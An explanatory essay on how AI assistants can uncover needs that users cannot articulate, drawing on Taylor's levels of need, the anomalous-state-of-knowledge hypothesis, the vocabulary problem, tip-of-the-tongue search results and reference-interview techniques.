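# How AI assistants can work out what users want when the users cannot put it into words

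## Why a request often differs from the need behind it

A request is what a user types to an AI assistant. The need is whatever would help the user, whether or not the user can say what that is. The two often match, and someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol usually wants that number. But people also ask for things that will not help them, because they lack the word for what they want, misjudge what would solve their problem, have not made up their minds, or are asking on someone else's behalf. Librarians met this difficulty at the reference desk long before chatbots existed. The designers of early search systems met it again, and most of the vocabulary for describing it comes from these two groups.

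### Taylor's four levels

Robert Taylor's 1968 paper *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* gives the best-known account of why a request often differs from the need behind it. It describes four levels of need, the last of which is the question the librarian hears. Suppose the person asking is a café owner who uses an AI assistant.

A café owner's visceral need is her real one, though it may be only a vague dissatisfaction that she can't put into words. She feels uneasy whenever she opens the bank statement. Her conscious need is an ill-defined mental description of the trouble. If she told a friend about it, she would ramble that the café is full every day but still short of money at the end of the month, so perhaps the prices are too low, the kitchen wastes too much, or there is one person too many working on Saturdays. Her formalized need is a rational, concrete question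 about which of the things she sells lose money once she counts ingredients and staff time. Her compromised need is that question recast to suit what she expects the system to deliver. She has heard that the assistant is good with spreadsheets, so she asks for a formula that adds up column C wherever column B says "cake".

The assistant can answer that perfectly. The formula will give her total cake sales and leave her no wiser about whether cake pays.

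Taylor treated the levels as convenient points on a continuum. He thought a librarian's skill was in working back with the visitor from the compromised question to the formalized one, and sometimes to the conscious one, before planning a search.

Taylor reported that visitors who do not know the librarian well tend to start with a narrow, well-defined question, and may even name a particular document. Many of them see the librarian as part of the machinery. "For most people, I am the information system", one librarian told him. Visitors can often say why they want something but cannot define what it is, so they ask for something very specific, as if ashamed to show their ignorance. His interviewees remembered a request for a directory address that grew into a search on molds, and a request for a copy of *Aviation Week* that was prompted by a company proposal on commercial aviation. Another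 visitor asked to verify that a certain place existed but needed information on rat repellents. A librarian whom the visitor accepts as a colleague hears an earlier and more useful version of the question, and Taylor thought that librarians earned this acceptance by knowing the subject.

Chatbots remove one cause of the compromise, because users no longer have to guess at catalogue headings. *From Queries to Conversations* (2025), a paper on how people look for information with generative AI, describes users who phrase commands in ordinary language, add personal details and try out conversational approaches. This should reveal more of the need. The café owner also used ordinary language, but her belief about what the assistant is for narrowed her request. She will not mention the bank statement until she thinks the assistant could help with it.

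### How good the evidence for the levels is

Taylor's scheme is closer to an informed description than to a research finding, though its familiarity in library science makes it easy to mistake for the latter. He recorded interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with special librarians, who serve companies and research organisations. He chose them because their clients bring substantive questions and judge the answers critically. He left out public and academic librarians, whose teaching duties and staffing limit how far they can pursue a question. The article does not give the number of interviews. In the longer report behind it, *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries* (1967), Taylor thanked specialists at TRW Systems, the RAND Corporation and Bell Laboratories, among others. He also had about twenty undergraduates write accounts of their own searches. He called quantitative data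 on the process non-existent, and in the report he added that a study on this scale probably could not generate any.

The levels did not come from the interviews either. Taylor (1962) had already set out all four in *The process of asking questions*, five years before the interview report. The interviews produced a list of five things that librarians try to learn from a visitor, including the purpose of the inquiry. In *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, an evidence-based review of the 1968 article, Pikas (2007) pointed out that the article's most cited passage is not based on the research reported there, and that Taylor's earlier work credits the levels partly to another author. Pikas also found that the methods were not described in enough detail to judge, but recommended that librarians reread the article every year.

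The first serious attempt to tell the levels apart by measurement seems to have come half a century later, in Ruthven's 2019 paper *The language of information need*. Ruthven examined some 300 recent papers that cited Taylor and found that none offered an empirical way to distinguish the levels. Ruthven then collected more than 1,100 posts from British internet forums on diabetes, student finance, young motherhood and sexual health. Ruthven classed a post as formalized if the writer clearly stated what information they wanted, and as conscious if the writer described a situation and asked, in effect, what others would do. A second coder agreed reasonably well with this sorting. The conscious posts were at least about twice as long as the formalized ones (on the diabetes forum, they averaged 164 words against 70), and in all four forums they contained more words expressing anxiety and anger.

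This supports a real difference between people who can state a question and people who can only describe a predicament, but it does not show that anyone moves from one to the other in Taylor's order. Ruthven also left out the visceral need, because nobody can write it down, and the compromised need, because a forum has no information system for people to fit their questions to. The compromised need matters most for an assistant, and that part of the scheme still rests on the experience of Taylor's librarians.

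### The anomalous state of knowledge

Around 1980, a group of British researchers turned the same observation into an argument about search engines. In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) described their starting point, the anomalous state of knowledge (ASK), as a restatement and perhaps an extension of Taylor's ideas. They hypothesised that an information need arises when a person recognises an anomaly, meaning a gap or inadequacy, in what they know about a topic or situation, and that the person generally cannot specify precisely what would resolve it.

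Belkin and his co-authors argued against the "best match" principle, by which a search system returns the text that most resembles the request. They found that it rests on two assumptions. The first is that users can specify what they require. If a user leaves out an important aspect of the problem, the system cannot match on it, and texts about that aspect rank low or never appear. The second is that a request and a useful document are the same kind of text, so that the request can serve as a sketch of the ideal document. But a document sets out what its author knows about a topic, in a coherent form, whereas a request sets out what the user does not know. There is no obvious reason for the two to resemble each other. The text that would help the café owner is probably a guide to costing a menu, full of phrases like "gross margin" and "portion cost", which she would be unlikely to use unless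 she already knew much of the answer.

Belkin and colleagues accepted that a person sometimes knows exactly what information is missing, and that matching works well then. Their claim was that people more usually don't know, which they called obvious rather than proving. They chose to test whether a system design based on the theory was feasible, rather than derive falsifiable predictions from it. They concluded that a system should collect a description of the user's problem and goals instead of asking the user to specify the missing information.

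The complaint about resemblance is much weaker for a language model, which composes its answer instead of fetching the nearest stored text. The assumption that users can specify what they need remains almost unchanged, because an assistant that follows a request literally still relies on the user to have mentioned everything that matters.

### Five ways a request and a need come apart

The levels describe how close a user is to putting a need into words. To decide what to do first, an assistant has to know what is stopping the user, and there are at least five possibilities.

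A user may know exactly what they want but not what it is called. A homeowner might ask for "the folded metal strip where the porch roof meets the house wall", which builders call flashing. The assistant should first offer the name, or two or three candidates with a short description of each, since someone who has seen the thing will recognise it at once. Asking about the homeowner's wider goals would waste time because the goal is already clear.

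Candidates are of little use to someone who knows the problem but not what would solve it. The café owner was in this situation, which the ASK hypothesis describes, before she thought of spreadsheets. She could not have picked the right remedy from a list of five, but she could have said what she had noticed, when it began and what she had tried, so the assistant should ask about those things first. Asking her to be more specific about what she wanted would have left her to work out the solution herself.

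A user who asks for one thing in order to get another is harder to spot. Programmers call this the XY problem, in which a person needs Y, believes that X will achieve it, and asks only about X. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks how to install a louder stereo when the trouble is a rattling engine. In *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a baker whose frosting keeps sliding off her cupcakes asks what to add to thicken it, but the cakes are still warm and the frosting will slide until they cool. Both requests are clear, and neither is quite a compromised need in Taylor's sense. The baker, for example, has not trimmed her question to suit the assistant but is wrong about the cause. The ASK hypothesis also fits her badly, because it begins with a gap in knowledge that the user has recognised. For *Right answers to wrong questions*, Kilian,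 Elsweiler and Ruthven (2025) interviewed information clerks and found that well-formed, seemingly reasonable requests can be the problem, whereas earlier research had concentrated on unclear ones.

Kilian (2025), in a summary under the same title, suggests holding back the precise answer and asking what the person is trying to achieve. This is good advice when the goal is unclear. In the frosting example the goal is clear, so the assistant can go straight to the kind of reply that Yerukola and colleagues take as their standard, which addresses the request as stated, explains the mistaken belief, and offers something that serves the goal. Addressing the stated request matters because it is sometimes what the person needs. The team began with 1,994 questions from Stack Overflow and its sister sites in which somebody had mentioned an XY problem, and dropped about one in eight because a language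 model acting as judge found the literal answer more helpful. This suggests that even experienced helpers may see a hidden need where there is none.

The models they tested made the opposite mistake. On 102 mostly everyday questions, collected by hand, the human replies centred on the underlying goal 82% of the time, compared with 29 to 36% for five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because the researchers picked exchanges in which the pattern was already evident. Still, the same models usually chose the better reply when given two, and most fell short of the human replies even when told the user's real goal, so working out the need is evidently only part of the difficulty.

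Wu and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. They took existing tests of AI agents, left each task intact, and added a confident but wrong suggestion from the user about how to solve it. Scores fell in 29 of 30 pairings of model and test. The worst relative drop was 46.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on command-line tasks, where its success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. These agents followed the bad advice even though they still had the original task and did not have to guess at a need.

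Some users have not settled on a goal. Suppose a man asks for a speech for his sister's wedding but doesn't yet know whether it should be funny. If the assistant asks about tone, he will shrug or invent an answer on the spot. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) notes that developers mostly teach models to carry out instructions or elicit them, while users often arrive without fully formed goals. It presents a method for training assistants to help people form an intention. For the speech, the natural first response is to offer two or three quite different short openings for him to react to, although what he ends up wanting will then depend partly on what he was shown.

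Finally, the user may be passing on someone else's question. Melissa Gross, a library researcher at Florida State University, calls a question that one person thinks up and gives to another to resolve an imposed query. *Imposed information seeking in public libraries and school library media centres* (Gross, 2001) reports a survey of 1,107 adults who had asked reference librarians questions in 13 California public libraries. A quarter said the information was for somebody else. Of these, 35% were there for a child, 16% for a spouse, 16% for an instructor, and 12% for an employer. The full share was likely higher, because the survey excluded minors, many of whom probably came with school assignments. But the questionnaire asked whom the information was for, so the quarter may include people who had not been asked to help, such as a father looking something up for his daughter. Gross had seen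 such unprompted help among schoolchildren and called it the gift query.

The figures for AI assistants have the same ambiguity. Axios' *Phones fuel more personal AI prompts* (2026) reports that, in a set of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, roughly one in seven of those about managing symptoms and conditions were on behalf of someone else, often a child, an ageing parent or a partner. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that 46 to 64% of health conversations were about the user's own health and that questions about a dependent were uncommon. Neither source separates questions that came from a parent's own worry from questions that somebody else had framed.

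Someone who asks a question on another person's behalf may not be able to explain its purpose. Taylor heard of a case in which a vice president sent a capable researcher to the library with a question, and the librarian had to bring the vice president into the conversation without embarrassing the researcher. An assistant can begin by asking who the answer is for and exactly what that person said. If a student cannot say what a teacher meant by "primary sources", the assistant does better to state which meaning it has assumed and suggest one question for the student to ask the teacher, because the student's guess would add nothing.

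## When the user knows the thing but not its name

The homeowner who wants flashing can picture the metal strip and would recognize it in a shop, but he doesn't know what it's called. Early computer users had the same problem when they had to type the name of a command or a file. In the 1980s, a group at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, measured how often the words people chose failed to match the names the computer used.

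### The vocabulary problem

Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words that people spontaneously chose for things in five domains where someone might use a computer. In every domain, two people favoured the same term for the same thing less than 20% of the time. If a system recognises only its designer's favourite word for each thing, 80 to 90% of attempts will fail in many common situations.

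The group had already described four collections of such words in *Human Factors and Behavioral Science*, a 1983 special issue of the Bell System Technical Journal. In the first study, 48 secretarial and high school students wrote instructions telling a typist how to make corrections marked on a page. They met each kind of correction twice, and the probability that a student used the same verb both times was only 0.34. At New York University, 337 students described common items, from a lime to Lucille Ball, for someone else to guess. Thirty New Jersey homemakers put second-hand goods into categories, and 24 cooks, from beginners to cookery teachers, gave index words for 188 recipes.

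The arithmetic behind such figures is short. Suppose people use seven words for some object, one with probability 0.3, one with probability 0.2 and five with probability 0.1 each. Two people agree on a given word if both happen to pick it, so its chance is its probability squared, and the chance that they agree at all is the sum over the seven words:

0.3² + 0.2² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.18

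A designer who labels the object with the first word that occurs to her is choosing from the same list as the users, so on average her label fails 82% of them. If she surveys users and picks the most common word, it works for 30%. The three most common words together work for 60%, and she needs all seven to cover everyone. Even the best single label can't work for a larger share of users than the square root of the agreement rate, because the square of the most common word's probability is one of the terms added up to get that rate. When the agreement rate is below 0.20, that share is less than 45%.

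Real lists contain more rare names than this one. For the common items, even 15 names each covered only 60 to 80% of the words people used. Expertise didn't help either. Two expert cooks choosing index words for other experts agreed with probability 0.11, while two novices writing for novices agreed with probability 0.32. Bates (1996), in *Human, Database, and Domain Factors in Content Indexing and Access*, describes the same pattern in a 1954 experiment in which 340 library students suggested subject headings for six books. They produced an average of 62 different headings per book, and Bates calculates that the most common heading averaged 29% of the suggestions. Bates thinks people overlook the problem because they don't notice these differences in conversation, such as when one person says "forest" and the other says "woods".

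Furnas and colleagues' remedy is unlimited aliasing. The system stores every word users are known to have used and counts how often they meant each thing by it. When someone types one of those words, the system shows the few things they most likely meant and lets them choose. The table uses the 1983 data to compare this approach with simpler schemes. The lower figure in each range comes from choosing names on half the data and testing them on the other half. The higher figure comes from testing names on the same data used to choose them, which overstates performance.

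| What people named | Two people agree | Best single name works | One of the best three names works | Every word stored, three guesses shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 text corrections | 11% | 19–22% | 42–49% | 40–53% |
| 50 common items | 12% | 26–28% | 42–48% | 58–88% |
| 64 goods for sale | 14% | 26–34% | 45–59% | 47–96% |
| 188 recipes | 18% | 31–36% | 58–67% | 26–46% |

Unlimited aliasing does well for the common items and apparently badly for the recipes. This is partly because the columns for names count a word as a success even when it also fetches other recipes, whereas the last column allows only three guesses. But no list of synonyms can fix the other problem, which is that many dishes share the same word. "Chicken", for example, fits dozens of them. The Bell System Technical Journal article concluded that to do better, a system would need several words from the user, or a dialogue.

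The study also covered only people who had a definite object in front of them. The researchers left out users with no clear idea of what they wanted because that state is hard to produce reliably in a laboratory. The results therefore apply to people like the homeowner and should not be extended to people like the café owner.

### Aliases from a language model

Developers no longer have to survey users for aliases, at least for things that people write about. The 1983 article suggested looking for hidden structure in how people use words, so that a system could treat near-equivalents alike. *Computer information retrieval using latent semantic structure*, a later US patent, applied a statistical method of this kind to documents. In its worked example, with nine technical titles, the method returned two relevant titles that shared no words with the request. Language models go much further,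 since they learn which words people use for the same thing from an enormous amount of text. They also use the whole description. When 25 people read the New York University students' full descriptions, they guessed the item about 80% of the time, far more often than any single-keyword scheme could reliably do. The 1983 article suggested that this success might owe less to grammar than to statistical knowledge of which things are likely and what words tend to refer to them. Language models gain much of that knowledge in training.

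An AI model can't reliably supply names that only one organisation uses unless it can look them up. Patrick Durusau, who blogs about differences in naming, wanted to rent a device for moving his refrigerator. He rang equipment shops, described the device and gave them the manufacturer's name, Airsled. The last shop said it had no such device and offered alternatives. That evening he found the shop's listing for it online, under "700lb Air Appliance Mover Dolly". A model might well suggest "appliance mover" as another name for an Airsled, but it would need to search the shop's listings to find the name used there. The same goes for a company's internal project names, or a product that came out last week.

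### Tip-of-the-tongue search

The homeowner may never have known the word "flashing", but other people once knew the name and have forgotten it. Researchers use the term "tip-of-the-tongue search" for looking for a film, book, place or person one has come across before but cannot name. The psychologists Brown and McNeill, who first induced the tip-of-the-tongue state in experiments, found that people in it often remember something about the word, such as its first letter or number of syllables.

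People's memories of films are messier. One request in a public test collection describes a black-and-white comedy, an "unknown charlie chaplin sort of movie", in which two people in a horse costume cause mayhem and escape on a bicycle. The film is *Another Fine Mess*, which stars Laurel and Hardy. The writer mentioned Chaplin as a comparison, but a search engine that matched the name literally would return the wrong films.

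In an early study from 2021, Jaime Arguello and colleagues examined such requests systematically by annotating posts about films. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the annotations showed people relying heavily on three kinds of information: what happened in the film, when and with whom they saw it, and what they have already searched for. Of these, only the plot is likely to appear in an encyclopedia article about the film. A remark like "I watched this with my father" may still help an assistant narrow down the release date, because the film must have come out by the time they watched it.

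Some of the details users remember are wrong. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give the example of a user who thinks the actor in a film was Tom Hanks when it was Bill Paxton. Ordinary keyword search gives extra weight to rare words such as surnames, so the mistake can rank Hanks's films above the right one. Librarians face the same problem when visitors misremember a title.

A search that requires every remembered detail to match will often fail, even when the user's memory is good. Suppose a user looking for a film gives five details, each with an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the search will miss the film about 41% of the time. It is better to treat each detail as evidence for or against a film. On the same assumptions, matching a detail makes a film nine times better supported than contradicting it would (0.9 against 0.1).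 A film that matches four details and contradicts one is therefore 81 times better supported than a film that matches two and contradicts three, if they were equally likely to begin with. An assistant need not do this calculation, but it should be willing to suggest a film without Tom Hanks even if the user remembers him in it, and to mention the mismatch.

People can be sure of a false memory, so a user's expressions of doubt may not be a very good guide to which details to distrust. In the 2025 competition described next, a keyword run labelled "hedge aware" scored 0.176, compared with 0.170 for plain keyword search.

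### The TREC 2025 results

TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a long-running series of competitions organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the third year of its contest on tip-of-the-tongue search. Each system received 622 descriptions and had to find the Wikipedia article that matched each one, out of 6.4 million articles.

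The descriptions came from three sources. The organisers took 172 from I Remember This Movie, a website where people ask strangers to identify films. NIST staff wrote another 150 after looking at pictures of celebrities, landmarks and films. A staff member's description counted only if they recognised the subject, could not name it, and afterwards confirmed from its Wikipedia page that it was what they had in mind. Two language models, GPT-4o and a small Llama model, each wrote 150 of the remaining 300 from summaries of Wikipedia articles. Both models had instructions to play a forgetful person, with a suggestion to include one or two plausible errors.

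Nine groups, including the organisers, submitted 32 runs. The official score is 1 if the right article comes first, 0.5 if it comes third, about 0.29 if it comes tenth, and 0 if it is not in the first thousand. A group called SRCB had the four best runs, with average scores from 0.65 to 0.68. The next best run, from a Georgia Tech group, scored 0.41. The organisers' better keyword baseline scored 0.17, and fewer than half of the other runs beat it.

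SRCB's main advantage was that it found the right article more often. Its best run listed the right article for 91% of the descriptions, compared with 66% for Georgia Tech and 49% for the keyword baseline. Ranking also mattered. A run from the webis group listed the right article more often than Georgia Tech's did (76%) but placed it lower and scored 0.37. SRCB trained on outside data as well as the official set, but that cannot fully explain its result, because a run that scored 0.15 did the same. The overview does not describe SRCB's method.

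Zhou, Mehta and Miyaguchi (2026), of Georgia Tech, describe their system in *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025*. They first asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to name up to 20 Wikipedia articles from memory. On the competition's test set, the right article was among its first ten suggestions for 35% of the descriptions, and the later suggestions hardly raised that figure. A search by similarity of meaning put the right article in its first ten results for 14% of the descriptions and in its first thousand for 55%. When the model can name the article, it tends to do so early, while the search can find articles that the model misses. The group's best run merged both sets of results with those of a keyword search and had Gemini reorder them.

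How often Gemini found the answer depended on where the descriptions came from. On two earlier sets of real posts about films, Gemini alone found 14 to 17% of the answers. On the 2024 test set, whose descriptions were synthetic, it found about 64%. Arguello and colleagues also found that the real film posts were harder on average than the other 2025 descriptions. This makes sense if people ask strangers only after ordinary searches have failed. Users who have merely forgotten a famous name are easier to help, and are probably much more common among chatbot users. Better models will have raised these figures since 2025, but it is hard to tell by how much from this sort of test, because the models may have trained on the answers. The old film posts and their answers are on the public web, and only two participating groups were certain that none of their runs used a model trained on the test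 data.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a language model more cautiously. They had a small one turn each description into a compact query, adding technical vocabulary and well-supported aliases but never guessing at a name the user had not given or clearly implied. Compared with the raw descriptions, the rewritten ones raised the share of right articles found by about 21%, and a measure of how high they ranked in the top ten by about 34%. The instructions also told the model to remove phrases such as "I think it was", so later stages of the search could not take the user's doubt into account. This is in tension with the paper's own warning about Tom Hanks.

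In a conversation, an assistant can guess as well as search. If it names three films and says which of the user's remembered details fit each, the user will often recognize the right one immediately. If none is right, the assistant can use the user's reactions to improve its next attempt, a method known as relevance feedback.

### Giving the user the missing term

When the assistant explains how to replace the homeowner's "folded metal strip", it should tell him the strip is called "flashing" rather than silently translate his description. He can then ask for flashing at a builders' merchant, find a video of someone fitting it, or check the assistant's instructions against a manufacturer's. In 1996, Bates proposed a vocabulary "hub" for library systems that allowed a similar choice. It would connect the user's word to the system's index terms, either out of sight or where the user could pick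 up better words for the search.

Different words can lead to entirely different material. Bates showed this by searching AltaVista, a web search engine, for four versions of one interest, free speech on the internet. One version paired "First Amendment" with "Web", and another paired "intellectual freedom" with "Net". No result appeared in the top ten for more than one version. Search engines have since become much better at matching meaning, but the homeowner will still find the trade's word, not his own, on shop shelves and in building regulations, so he needs to know that word, or both words if the trade commonly uses two.

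A wrong word can be worse than none, because it usually names some other real thing. Suppose the assistant tells the homeowner that his strip is a "drip edge", which is also a folded metal strip on a roof but runs along the outer edge. He will find shops that sell it and videos that show how to fit it, with no sign that he asked for the wrong part. In his case the harm is probably small, since a picture should be enough to show him the mistake. Furnas and his co-authors relied on this kind of recognition in 1983, when they assumed that users would choose from the list of candidates without error.

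That assumption fails when the user has never seen the thing they want named. A woman might ask what to call the spinning she feels for a few seconds whenever she turns over in bed. The likely answer is benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, which a clinician can often treat with a sequence of head movements. If the assistant says "Ménière's disease", a different cause of vertigo, she will find reputable pages about low-salt diets and hearing loss. She has no mental picture to check them against, so she may conclude that she will lose her hearing. TREC's scoring would treat her case and the homeowner's the same, because a wrong answer gets no credit whether or not anyone believes it.

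The wrong term may also persist. Brennan (1996) observed in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* that wording varies a lot between conversations but little within one, because the partners settle on shared terms. The woman may therefore go on to ask what people with Ménière's disease should eat, and the assistant may assume she has been diagnosed with it, when she got the name from the assistant. Models that follow a user's mistaken suggestion as readily as those in *XYEval* could easily build on their own earlier error.

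So the assistant should give the term together with something the user can check. It can tell the woman that brief spinning set off by rolling over or looking up suggests positional vertigo, while attacks that last for hours and come with ringing or muffled hearing are more typical of Ménière's disease. She can check how long the spinning lasts even if she knows neither name. If the possible conditions differ only in something she cannot observe, the assistant should call its term a guess and suggest that she describe the symptoms to a doctor before mentioning the name.

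## Asking about the situation when the goal cannot be stated

If an assistant asks the café owner what she wants, she can only guess at a remedy, because she doesn't know what she needs rather than just lacking the word for it. But she can describe what she saw on the bank statement and why it worried her. Taylor's librarians also relied on people being able to describe their situation more easily than what they needed when they asked visitors the reason for a request.

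### What a librarian tries to learn

Taylor described five things librarians try to learn, which he called filters. He listed them roughly in the order they come up: the subject, the visitor's objective, the visitor's background, how the question fits the library's files, and the kind of answer the visitor will accept. The visitor may reveal several of them in a single remark.

Librarians ask about the subject to establish its limits. One visitor said he was interested in "contact terminals". The librarian, who knew some radio engineering, suggested the spring terminals in plugs and jacks and then soldered ones, before the visitor explained that he meant the wrapped type. At other times a librarian would run a short search and then ask whether the results were in the right area. An assistant can ask, "Which part of this are you dealing with?" or sketch an answer in two lines and ask whether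 it is on the right track. These questions suit people who know their subject. The visitor could reject the wrong terminals because he knew which ones he meant, but the café owner would have no grounds for choosing between "cash flow" and "profit margin".

Taylor thought the objective was probably the most critical of the five because it can change the whole inquiry. He thought that librarians who don't ask about it assume that the visitor knows what he wants, knows more than the librarian does and knows how to search, and he doubted all three assumptions. An assistant might ask, "What are you hoping to do once you have this?" Pikas notes that Taylor wanted even self-service systems to ask people for their objective, if only to make them think about the question.

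Librarians seem to ask about purpose less than this advice suggests. White (1998), in *Questions in reference interviews*, classified 610 questions from interviews that preceded database searches. About half were meant to verify something, and both sides focused on the subject and the service requested. Lin (2010), in *Neutral Questioning*, a review of interviewing technique, cites a study by Nordlie in which purpose or use accounted for about 30% of what visitors said but only 6% of what librarians asked. Visitors evidently offered much of this information without being asked.

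A librarian who knows a visitor's background can judge how to pitch the conversation and which questions will be welcome. One of Taylor's librarians asked strangers which group they worked in and who led it. In a library chat transcript quoted in *Are We Getting Warmer?* (Radford and Connaway, 2007), a librarian asked a student, "what year are you in?" An assistant rarely needs to ask anything so personal, and "How much of this have you done before?" is usually enough.

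Librarians also have to translate the question into terms that their catalogues and indexes can handle. One librarian compared the exchange to a game of chess, and Taylor observed that only the librarian knows the rules. Another said, "We redefine the problem to match the search strategy". The librarian can thus compromise the need again after the user has already done so. An assistant's equivalent of the catalogues and indexes is whatever it can read or search, so it might ask the café owner, "Can you send me the till reports and the supplier invoices?" It should also ask where a user has already looked. One librarian routinely asked for the most promising place to search, and a visitor's vague memory of some engineering proceedings from about 1963 was enough to start work on the problem.

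The last filter covers the form, length and deadline of an acceptable answer. If a visitor needs something in 30 minutes, that largely determines its form and how many questions the librarian can ask. Someone working outside their own field probably wants a review article rather than a full search. Asking "What would a useful answer look like, and when do you need it?" covers most of this. People also accept answers they shouldn't. One librarian guessed that only 1% of the chemists and engineers who received conflicting figures weighed them up, while others took the first one, averaged them or chose the one that best fitted their own. If an assistant's sources disagree, it should say which figure it trusts and why, even if the user asked only for the number.

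### Neutral questioning

Taylor's interviews gave librarians a list of things to find out but little guidance on how to ask. The best-known method of asking grew out of work by Brenda Dervin, a communication researcher who studied how people make sense of difficult situations. In *An Overview of Sense-Making Research* (1983), Dervin describes people as moving through a situation until something stops them and they face a gap in their understanding. They judge information by whether it helps them get going again.

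In one study, Dervin and others interviewed 24 patients of four Seattle doctors about their latest visit and collected 494 questions the patients had had. Patients who faced a decision had more questions about their choices. Worried patients had more questions about the state of their bodies, its causes and the treatment, while those who had met an obstacle had more about the reasons for treatment and its effects on their lives. How someone is stuck therefore gives a clue to what they want to know, but only a modest one, because questions from the same patient are not independent.

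Dervin also turned her theory into a way to conduct reference interviews, called neutral questioning, and began teaching it to librarians in 1981. Lin reports that by 1986 Dervin and two collaborators had trained more than 700 librarians. *Neutral questioning* (Dervin and Dewdney, 1986) describes the method, in which the librarian asks about the situation behind the question, the gap the visitor faces and how the visitor expects to use the help. The table gives some of their questions, as Lin reprints them, with versions that would sound more natural in a chat.

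| What the question is about | Wording for librarians | Wording for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | "Tell me how this problem arose." | "What happened that made you ask about this now?" |
| Gap | "What seems to be missing in your understanding of X?" | "What have you worked out so far, and where did you get stuck?" |
| Use | "How are you planning to use this information?" | "What will you do once you have this?" |

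All of these are open questions, which people can answer in their own words. A closed question limits the answer to yes or no or to the choices offered. One example from Radford and Connaway's transcripts is "Do you want the Trenton or Washington representatives?" A librarian who asks a closed question is also guessing which distinction matters, and the visitor may not care about that distinction or may not understand it.

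An open question can be as hard to answer as a closed one. Lin imagines a library visitor who has enjoyed a piece of music and wants to read about its composer, of whom he knows almost nothing. If the librarian asks whether the composer is famous, or classical or popular, he can't say, and he may feel foolish and give up. He can't answer an open question like "Which school of music does the composer belong to?" either. But he could answer "How did you come across this composer?", and if he heard the music at a concert last week, the programme will name the piece. He can answer this question from his own experience, which he knows better than the librarian does, whereas the other three require knowledge he came to the library to find.

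A librarian who asks neutral questions still decides what the conversation is about. Lin counts this as an advantage over open questions, which can produce long answers that don't help with the search. Textbook writers advise against adding an example to a neutral question, as in "What would you like to know about antique dolls? Prices?", because the example can act as a closed question. But Lin thinks that people whose need is still vague sometimes require an example before they can answer, and that the librarian should watch how they react to it.

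Designers have begun to model software on the reference interview. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) uses this approach to find out what people want to see in their feeds, on the grounds that such preferences, like a library visitor's needs, often emerge only in conversation.

### The trouble with "why"

Librarians often hear that they should avoid asking "Why do you want this?", although it is the shortest question about someone's purpose. Dewdney and Michell (1997), in *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*, used linguistics and philosophy to explain the advice. A "why" question is ambiguous, which can lead to unproductive or even hostile replies. The librarian may mean "What is it for, so that I can search better?", while the visitor hears "What entitles you to it?" and starts to justify the request.

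The misunderstanding is more likely when people don't realise that they are in an interview, and Lin reports that many library visitors don't. Someone who asks how to look up the birth rate for the past ten years expects directions, so "Why do you want the birth rate?" sounds irrelevant at best. Users also know that AI assistants sometimes refuse requests, so a man who asks which painkillers are dangerous to take together may read "why?" as the first step towards a refusal.

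Dewdney and Michell propose two remedies: the librarian can explain why they are asking the question, or they can ask it indirectly. Lin, for example, suggests telling the visitor that the librarian may be able to find more suitable material if the visitor can say something about the purpose. Lin also suggests dealing with the stated request first. A librarian who is asked where the statistics journals are should point to them and then ask what the visitor hopes to look up. An assistant can do the same with the café owner's spreadsheet. It gives her the formula for adding up cake sales and then says, "This gives your total cake sales before costs. If you tell me what prompted the question, I can help with that too, for example if you're trying to find out whether cake makes a profit."

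Asking for context also gives people permission to go into detail. Ross, Nilsen and Radford (2019), in *Conducting the Reference Interview*, point out that in ordinary conversation it is rude to repeat oneself or talk at length about oneself. Visitors who follow those rules at the reference desk leave out what the librarian needs to know. The librarian can let them know that the usual rules don't apply by saying something like "a few sentences of background would help".

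The second remedy is to replace "why" with a neutral question, typically "How would this help you?" The librarian may need to ask it more than once. In an example from Dewdney and Michell, which Lin retells, a visitor wants material on earthquakes. The librarian asks how it would help, and the visitor says it would show whether China has ever had one. The librarian asks how knowing that would help, and the visitor explains that they have to write a report about a natural disaster in some country. Earthquakes in China are only one way to do the assignment, so the librarian can suggest a flood or a volcano for which the library has better books.

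Dervin had already used such chains in research interviews, repeating "And, how did that help?" until the respondent thought the chain had ended. An assistant should stop sooner. If asked one more question, the visitor with the report would probably have answered "so that I pass geography", which is true but doesn't affect which books would help.

### The 1982 design study

Belkin and colleagues wanted to find out whether a search system could work from users' descriptions of their problems, as the ASK hypothesis suggested it should. They interviewed 23 people who had come to a University of London service that searched databases for staff and students. Over a month they approached everyone who arrived for a search, and nobody refused. They also interviewed four master's students who were starting their theses.

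Before the usual preparations for a search, the interviewer asked one basic question, which invited people to talk for a few minutes about their research, the problem that had led them to ask for a search and the sort of information they wanted from it. The researchers wanted people to describe their work rather than the documents they hoped to find, although the end of the question does invite them to say something about the documents. They added eight written requests from the service's files to the 27 transcripts. They chose these because the writers had included details of their research.

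A program then turned each description into a network of words. It discarded common words, reduced the rest to their stems and scored every pair of stems by how close together they occurred:

score = 100 / (1 + *r*)

Here *r* is 1 if the two words are next to each other, 2 if they are elsewhere in the same sentence and 3 if they are in neighbouring sentences of the same paragraph. Words further apart score nothing. The program added up the scores each time a pair occurred. If a student said "business management" once and used the two words separately in one much later sentence, the pair would score 50 + 33, or about 83. The researchers drew the 40 strongest links as a map, with thicker lines for stronger links.

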